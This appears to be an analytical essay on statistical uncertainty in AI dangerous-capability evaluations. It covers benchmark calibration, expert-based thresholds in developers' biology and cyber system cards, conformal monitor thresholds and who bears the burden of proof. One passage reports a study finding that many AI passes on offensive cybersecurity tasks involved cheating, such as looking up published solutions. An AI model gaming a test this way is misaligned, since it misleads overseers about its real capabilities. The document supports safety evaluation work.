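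The draws also leave out some links between factors, such as that more criminals would probably attempt an attack that is more likely to succeed. Suppose there are equally likely to be either 100 attackers with a 10% success rate or 300 with a 30% success rate, and each makes one attempt. The expected number of successes is 50, but drawing the two factors independently gives 40, which is a fifth too low. An analytic correction would have the same error if $V_1$ had zeros in place of the covariances.

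The resulting distribution describes uncertainty about the average annual damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates total risk when rare, extreme attacks account for much of the damage. They recommend modelling such attacks separately.

The reported simulations also leave out the test step. They treat the model's capability as known with certainty to match one benchmark task, although the right task is hard to determine. On BountyBench, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities, the researchers ranked 47 tasks by difficulty. The best system they knew of had solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. These ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they put the system's limit at task 14. Counting the solved tasks would have put the limit at task 5, and using the hardest solved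 task would have put it at task 41.

These simulations therefore omit the error in the AI system's limit, the one error that a naive standard error includes. This is simple to fix because the model already accepts a distribution over capability levels. The simulations could draw the limit as well as the expert in each run.

### Models that have outgrown the curve

Models now solve essentially all of Cybench. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model had solved each of the 35 puzzles it was given in all ten attempts. Anthropic called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about the capabilities of leading models.

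A perfect score leaves almost no sampling error in the test step, but the score could still be biased. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 offensive cybersecurity tasks and found that 37% of passes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions. Earlier audits found much less cheating. For example, a NIST audit found it in 0.3% of Cybench logs.

Cheating on old puzzles doesn't explain the more recent results. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls than an earlier simulation and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both models broke in without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The pilot's curve stops at the Frog WAF puzzle, so any two models that can solve it would get the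 same probability, however much they differ on harder tasks.

When the experts made their estimates, models reliably solved puzzles with first solve times up to about half an hour. The estimates for the last three puzzles, with first solve times of two to five and a half hours, were therefore about models that didn't exist yet. Experts could now base their answers on what such models do. The new results weaken group B's argument that puzzle-solving models would struggle with many connected problems, and users need less skill when a model works without help. Both points make group A's higher figures more plausible, although breaking into a simulated network is not the same as developing malware for a real attack.

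The 25% starting figure may also be out of date, because criminals and defenders have changed their methods since the forecasters chose it. Cybench no longer meets SaferAI's rule that a benchmark must still separate the leading models, so experts would have to make new estimates using harder tasks.

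## A benchmark score compared with a risk threshold set on held-out items

The experts in SaferAI's pilot converted a score into a probability of harm, but developers rarely do this. More often, they set a threshold on the benchmark itself and check whether the model's score is above or below it. Whether the score's error bar needs a correction depends on where the threshold came from.

### How developers set their thresholds

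Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, in words. In Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for example, a model reaches the first level for cyberattacks if it helps attackers enough to add severe expected harm. No benchmark score is equivalent to that description, so Google also sets alert thresholds, which should warn it that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. Google calls the resulting margin a safety buffer.

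OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 give thresholds for individual biology evaluations. The table shows some of these thresholds.

| Evaluation | Threshold | Origin of the threshold | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: virology troubleshooting | 31% | 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% |
| OpenAI: errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.4% |
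| OpenAI: errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.4% |
| OpenAI: effects of mutations on a protein | 0.60 | Judgement, informed by a survey of 14 experts | 0.40 |
| Anthropic: two long virology tasks | 0.80 | Chosen | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Anthropic: virology troubleshooting | 0.221 | Average of expert scores | 0.58 |
| Anthropic: RNA sequence design | First mark: 75th percentile; second: top score | 57 people | Above the first mark |

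OpenAI gives each of its thresholds as a single number with no standard error. Anthropic gives intervals for its models' scores on the virology questions, but not for the experts' average of 0.221. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, Google took the human results from the original study and computed error bars for the models by resampling 24 runs.

The choice of statistic affects the two virology thresholds much more than sampling error does. Both companies use questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the same human average of 22.1% appears in both system cards. Anthropic uses that average as its threshold, while OpenAI uses the 80th percentile, which it estimates at 31%, about 9 points higher. If the virologists' scores roughly follow a normal curve, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 11 points. With 36 virologists, the standard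 error would then be about 2 points for the average and about 3 for the 80th percentile. Neither the choice of statistic nor sampling error affects the verdict here, because both models score above 55%.

### A threshold chosen in the benchmark's own units

The worked examples from here on are hypothetical, except where a developer is named. They use the model from the first example, which got 60% of 400 questions right with a naive standard error of 2.4 points.

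If a developer simply picks 65% as its threshold, the threshold has no sampling error, so the naive standard error needs no correction. The model is 2.0 of those standard errors below the threshold. Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 for the long virology tasks has no sampling error either. Chance could easily explain why the score of 0.81 is above it, but only through the test data.

OpenAI's threshold of 0.60 is a less clear case. OpenAI chose it after surveying 14 experts and discussing the question internally, and acknowledged that setting a threshold for this task is difficult. If OpenAI had committed itself to using the experts' average answer, the threshold would be an estimate. Because 0.60 was a choice, the doubt about it is whether OpenAI chose the right number, not how large its standard error is.

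A developer can also choose or move a threshold after seeing the result, and no standard error accounts for that freedom. Under Google's framework, if a model reaches an alert threshold but remains far from the critical level, the response may include updating the alert threshold. This can be sensible, because an alert threshold is only an early warning. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges and passed the alert threshold. Google turned to a more realistic set of 13 challenges, and the model solved none from start to finish.

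Once the threshold is set, evaluators must decide what to compare with it. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, offer two options for uplift, the extra help that a model gives someone attempting a dangerous task. Developers may check whether the mean is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of its confidence interval is. The two checks can give different results. Against a chosen threshold of 63%, the model's score of 60% passes, but its one-sided 95% upper bound of 64% does not.

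Raman and colleagues add that if the interval overlaps the threshold, more work should follow with a larger sample. A larger sample works well here because all the uncertainty comes from the test data. If the model still scored 60% on about 720 questions, the upper bound would fall below 63%.

### A threshold estimated from a reference group

Now suppose the threshold is the accuracy of a group of experts, who got 68% of 150 held-out items right. The 150 items are the calibration data, and the group's true accuracy is the nuisance parameter. The 68% estimate has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points.

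The model is 8 points below the group, or 3.3 naive standard errors. The corrected standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{2.4^2+3.8^2}$, or 4.5 points, so the model is only 1.8 corrected standard errors below. If the model and the group were equally accurate, the model would fall at least this far below the group by chance about once in 26 tries, compared with once in nearly 2,000 under the naive calculation. Testing the model on unlimited questions would raise the 1.8 only to 2.1.

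The 3.8 points may also be too small, because the formula accounts for the number of items but not the number of people. Suppose ten experts each answered 15 of the items, and true accuracy among such experts has a standard deviation of 10 points. The group's accuracy then has a standard error of 4.9 points, and the model is only 1.5 standard errors below it. If each expert answered 150 items instead, the square-root formula would give a standard error of 1.2 points, but the true value would be 3.4. More items per expert can't bring it below 3.2 points, because ten other experts would have had a different average ability.

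On OpenAI's 108 questions about published protocols, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% if refusals count as correct, which OpenAI treats as a cautious upper estimate. The higher figure is 1.8 naive standard errors below the 54% threshold. If the 19 scientists' scores were about as spread out as the virologists' appear to be, the threshold would have a standard error of nearly 4 points, and the gap would be only 1.4 corrected standard errors, below the 1.645 needed for one-sided 95% confidence. The calculation is rough. If the scientists and the model answered the same questions, the error from the choice of questions would partly cancel, making the gap clearer. OpenAI's decision didn't depend on this result, because the model exceeded the thresholds on the other three evaluations of the same kind and OpenAI already treated it as highly capable in biology.

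Evaluators may also understate the error in the model's score. SecureBio reported a score of 52.0% ± 0.3% for a pre-release model on its 322 virology questions. By the square-root formula, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of 2.8 points, so the 0.3 probably reflects only repeated runs on the same questions. SecureBio also placed the model in the 100th percentile of human experts. If the comparison group was the 36 virologists, up to 8% of such experts could still beat the model, at 95% confidence.

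Estimating human performance precisely doesn't make that level of performance safe. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that evaluators often infer an AI system's safety by comparing it with people or older systems that nobody formally certified.

### A score converted into risk

The correction matters most when evaluators convert the score into risk and compare the result with a chosen limit. Let $s$ be the benchmark score and $r$ the probability that an attacker succeeds with the model's help. From earlier models whose scores and risks had both been estimated, the evaluators have fitted the line

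$$r = 0.20 + 0.8\,(s-0.40).$$

The level, which is the risk at a score of 40%, is 0.20, with a standard error of 0.02. The slope is 0.8, with a standard error of 0.15. The two errors are uncorrelated with each other and independent of the test data. The developer has chosen a limit of 0.41.

At a score of 0.60, the estimated risk is 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.20, or 0.36. The level and slope are the nuisance parameters. Writing $a$ for the level and $b$ for the slope, the two-step formula is

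$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r)\approx b^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat s)+\operatorname{Var}(\hat a)+(s-0.40)^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat b).$$

The table shows how much each quantity contributes.

| Quantity | Its standard error | Derivative of the risk | Contribution to the standard error | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.0245 | 0.8 | 0.020 | 23% |
| Level | 0.020 | 1 | 0.020 | 24% |
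| Slope | 0.150 | 0.20 | 0.030 | 53% |

The naive standard error is 0.020 because it includes only the first row. The corrected standard error is the square root of the sum of the three squares, or 0.041. This formula omits only the product of the errors in the slope and the score, which would add less than 1% to the variance.

For a one-sided 95% upper bound, the evaluators add 1.645 standard errors to the estimate. The naive bound of 0.39 is below the limit of 0.41, but the corrected bound of 0.43 is above it. The naive bound would be above the true risk only about 78% of the time.

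Collecting a larger sample, as Raman and colleagues advise, is not enough here if the evaluators add only test questions. With unlimited test questions, the first row of the table would become zero, but the bound would fall only to 0.42. To bring the bound below 0.41 with the same 400 test questions and the same estimates, the evaluators would need about 2.4 times as much calibration data. With twice as much calibration data, they would need about 560 test questions.

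### Scores far from the calibration data

An error in the slope has no effect at a score of 0.40, where the line pivots, and a larger effect the further a score is from 0.40. The next table applies the same line to other scores on 400 questions.

| Score | Estimated risk | Naive standard error | Corrected standard error | Slope's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0% |
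| 50% | 0.28 | 0.020 | 0.032 | 22% |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.020 | 0.041 | 53% |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.018 | 0.053 | 73% |
| 80% | 0.52 | 0.016 | 0.065 | 85% |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.012 | 0.079 | 91% |

The naive standard error falls as the score approaches 100%, because chance has little effect on the score of a model that gets nearly everything right. Meanwhile, the corrected standard error almost triples, and at a score of 90% it is more than six times the naive one.

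A reader can also work out the spread of the calibration scores from the published standard errors. In an ordinary regression, the standard deviation of those scores equals the standard error of the level divided by that of the slope. Here that is 0.02/0.15, or about 0.13, so most of the earlier models scored between about 27% and 53%. A score of 60% is 1.5 standard deviations above their average, and a score of 90% is almost four. As with question difficulties, the newest models tend to fall at or beyond the top of the calibration range.

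The corrected standard error still assumes that a straight line relates risk to score. A logistic curve with the same level and slope at a score of 40% stays within about 0.02 of the line for scores between 27% and 53%, so one could hardly tell the two apart from the calibration data. At a score of 60%, the curve gives a risk of 0.40 instead of 0.36, a difference slightly larger than the corrected standard error. At 90%, it gives 0.75 instead of 0.60. An evaluator using a calibration outside its range should therefore try several plausible shapes and report all the results.

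The errors in the level and slope are uncorrelated only because the line is centred on the average calibration score. The same line can be written as $r=-0.12+0.8s$, but then the intercept has a standard error of 0.063 and its error has a correlation of −0.95 with the slope's. A reader who used the published standard errors of the intercept and slope but ignored this correlation would calculate a calibration error of 0.11 at a score of 60%, three times the correct 0.036.

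### What holding items out achieves

Keeping the calibration items separate from the test items prevents overfitting to the questions. Evaluators might try many subsets of questions and keep the one whose scores best track the risk estimates for earlier models. Part of that close fit would be luck, as with the questions that an adaptive test selects, and evaluators could detect this by checking the fit on new questions. But they couldn't use new questions to detect whether the line relating scores to risk fits the particular models too closely, because a set of 12 models that makes the fit look better than it is would still do so on new questions. To check for that, evaluators have to hold out models as well.

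Holding items out can also remove the cross term, but not the calibration variance. The held-out items are still a finite sample, so a threshold estimated from 150 of them has the same 3.8-point standard error whether or not the model sees them.

For a simple average, holding items out can waste data, because an average involves no tuning and so can't overfit. The earlier design split 550 items into 150 for the experts and 400 for the model, and put the model 1.8 standard errors below the group. Splitting the items almost evenly would raise this to 2.0. If the experts and the model both answered all 550, and their results on each question had a correlation of 0.3, the same 8-point gap would be 3.3 corrected standard errors, because much of the luck in the choice of questions would cancel. But the experts would have to answer almost four times as many questions, and their time is usually the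 main cost.

Separate items don't guarantee independent errors. Evaluators who split a benchmark at random often put questions from the same task family on both sides. If those families happen to be easy for AI models, the earlier models' scores are too high, and the line gives too low a risk for any given score. But the new model's score is also too high, so the two errors offset each other. A shared grader can instead make the errors add up. Suppose the earlier models' scores come from an answer key, but one judge grades both the participants in the uplift studies behind the line and the new model's answers. If that judge is lenient, the line and the new score are both too high, and both errors raise the estimated risk.

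In the worked example, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in the score and the level would raise the corrected standard error from 0.041 to 0.046, and a correlation of −0.5 would lower it to 0.036. Reusing a model's answers in both steps also creates a correlation.

The number of models can limit precision just as the number of experts did. A line fitted to 12 models that each answered 400 questions uses 4,800 answers but has only 12 points. More questions would make each point more accurate but wouldn't add points. Related models provide less information than independent ones, as they do when evaluators estimate question difficulties. If the 12 models provided only as much information as six independent ones, the true standard errors of the level and slope would be √2 times the published ones, and the upper bound on the risk would rise from 0.43 to 0.45.

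### Thresholds set as quantiles

Many thresholds are quantiles, such as OpenAI's 80th percentiles. Others come from scores on held-out items. For example, an evaluator might run a monitor on 100 harmless transcripts and set the alarm at a suspicion score that 90% of harmless transcripts should fall below.

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for this kind of threshold without assuming that scores follow a normal curve or any other particular shape. The evaluator sorts the $n$ held-out scores and uses the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $k$ is $(n+1)$ times the target share, rounded up. With 100 scores and a target of 90%, that is the 91st. If the next score comes from the same source and there are no ties, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 possible places among the others, so the probability that it is no higher than the 91st is 91/101, or 90.1%. In general, the probability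 is $k/(n+1)$, which is never below the target.

This guarantee already allows for calibration error, so it needs no correction. But it is an average over all the calibration sets that the evaluator might have drawn, and the evaluator has only one. The share of future harmless transcripts that falls below the threshold from a particular set follows a beta distribution, with standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2\,(n+2)}}.$$

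When the threshold is set from 100 harmless scores with a 90% target, the true share of harmless scores below it has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across calibration sets. In 95% of calibration sets, that share is between about 84% and 95%. An evaluator who wants at least 95% confidence that the threshold is above 90% of harmless scores should choose the 96th-lowest score instead of the 91st.

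The same formula gives the uncertainty in percentiles based on small groups of people. The table assumes that the people were a random sample and that the developers chose the threshold by the rule above, so it only approximates what OpenAI and Anthropic did.

| Scores behind the threshold | Target | Standard deviation of the true percentile | Middle 95% of possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 scientists (unpublished protocols) | 80th | 10 points | 62nd to 98th |
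| 19 scientists (published protocols) | 80th | 9 points | 60th to 94th |
| 36 virologists | 80th | 6 points | 67th to 92nd |
| 57 people (RNA design) | 75th | 6 points | 64th to 86th |
| 100 held-out items | 90th | 3 points | 84th to 95th |

With 12 scientists, there is even a 7% chance that the true 80th percentile is above the best score in the group.

A threshold set at the top score also tends to rise with the number of participants. The best of 57 people is, on average, at about the 98th percentile of the population, and the best of 570 would be at about the 99.8th. Anthropic's second mark for RNA design has no sampling error if passing it means only that a model outperforms everyone tested so far, but if the mark represents the best people in the profession, it is an estimate and probably too low.

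The guarantee fails when the held-out scores are not interchangeable with the next one, as when the 100 transcripts come from ten task families and the next comes from a new family. If the chance of exceeding the threshold varies enough between families to give a within-family correlation of 0.3, the spread is closer to 6 points than 3. The guarantee also does not cover the AI model itself, because a rule based on expert scores applies to the next expert, and the model is not a random draw from the same profession.

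### Treating a published calibration as fixed

An evaluator can legitimately treat a published line as the accepted way to turn scores into risk and leave out its uncertainty. The comparison then tests whether the model's risk is below the limit according to that line, not whether the risk itself is below it.

A regulator could turn the risk limit into a threshold on the benchmark score. With the calibration line held fixed, the limit of 0.41 corresponds to a score of 66.25%. The model at 60% has a naive upper bound of 64%, so it complies. However, this threshold may be in the wrong place because of calibration error. If the regulator wants 95% confidence that a model at the threshold is within the risk limit, it has to allow for errors in the line's level and slope, which lowers the threshold to about 59%. Developers can then use the naive standard error when they compare a score with the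 new threshold, because the regulator has already accounted for the calibration error.

### Errors larger than the sampling error

One could also argue that the correction is a distraction, because the links between benchmarks and harm are so weak that the model of risk may be wrong altogether. Developers' own documents support part of this argument. For example, Google calls evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities "often highly uncertain proxies for actual harm".

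In OpenAI's results, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, below the threshold of 80%. Counting its refusals as right answers raised the score to 90%, above the threshold. This 27-point difference is more than four times the naive standard error.

The line in the worked example has a comparable weakness, because it gives the average risk of models with a certain score, and individual models can be more or less dangerous than that. If the evaluators fitted the line to 12 models, a standard error of 0.02 for its level implies that the models' risks scatter around it with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Some of that scatter may be noise in the risk estimates. If all of it reflects real differences between models, the upper bound for this model rises from 0.43 to 0.49.

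The correction is still worth making despite these errors, but it isn't enough on its own. The corrected interval shows the minimum uncertainty. If it includes the limit, the evaluators already know that the evidence is too weak. They only need to consider the line's shape and the meaning of the benchmark if the interval excludes the limit.

### Who bears the doubt

A wider interval makes it harder to show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. In the worked example, the 95% bounds on the risk are 0.29 and 0.43, and the limit of 0.41 lies between them. The developer would therefore need safeguards under a rule that requires them unless it shows that the risk is below the limit, but not under a rule that requires them only after someone shows that the risk is above the limit. Under Raman and colleagues' first option, which compares the mean with the limit, the model would pass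 with an estimate of 0.36.

The correction widens the range of inconclusive scores. With 400 questions and naive standard errors, a model that scores between 62% and 70% can't be placed on either side of the limit at 95% confidence. With corrected standard errors, that range is 58% to 80%. It grows more at the top, where the slope is the main source of error, so the correction adds more difficulty to proving a model dangerous than to proving it safe. An evaluator who adopts the correction without saying who bears the burden of proof may therefore protect the public less than before.

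Under Google's rule, if the evidence can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, Google labels the model as having reached it and applies mitigations. Google also includes a safety margin for the limits of its evaluations and risk models. OpenAI took a similar position on cybersecurity when it announced that it could not rule out critical capabilities. For its most severe biological threshold, however, OpenAI accepted point estimates below the marks as sufficient. GPT-6 Astra scored below them on all four current evaluations, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as having reached that threshold, although it says that its evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model could do.

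Raman and colleagues suggest setting the threshold well below the level of human experts, for instance halfway to it, especially for models whose weights the developer will publish and can't later withdraw. Such a wide margin can cover calibration error without anyone calculating it, but nobody knows how much error it covers. A developer that also reports an upper bound may count the same uncertainty twice.

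When a developer applies one line to many models, they all share its calibration error, but not their test errors. Over repeated calibrations, a model whose true risk is exactly at the limit would pass the naive test about 26% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Under any single calibration, however, most such models will pass if the line is too low, and almost none will if it is too high. A series of passes under the same calibration is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent results.

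The rule also affects which data developers have a reason to collect. Developers who must prove safety gain by paying for more uplift studies or more experts, because a small or outdated calibration makes safety harder to prove. If someone else must prove danger, the same weak calibration helps the developers.
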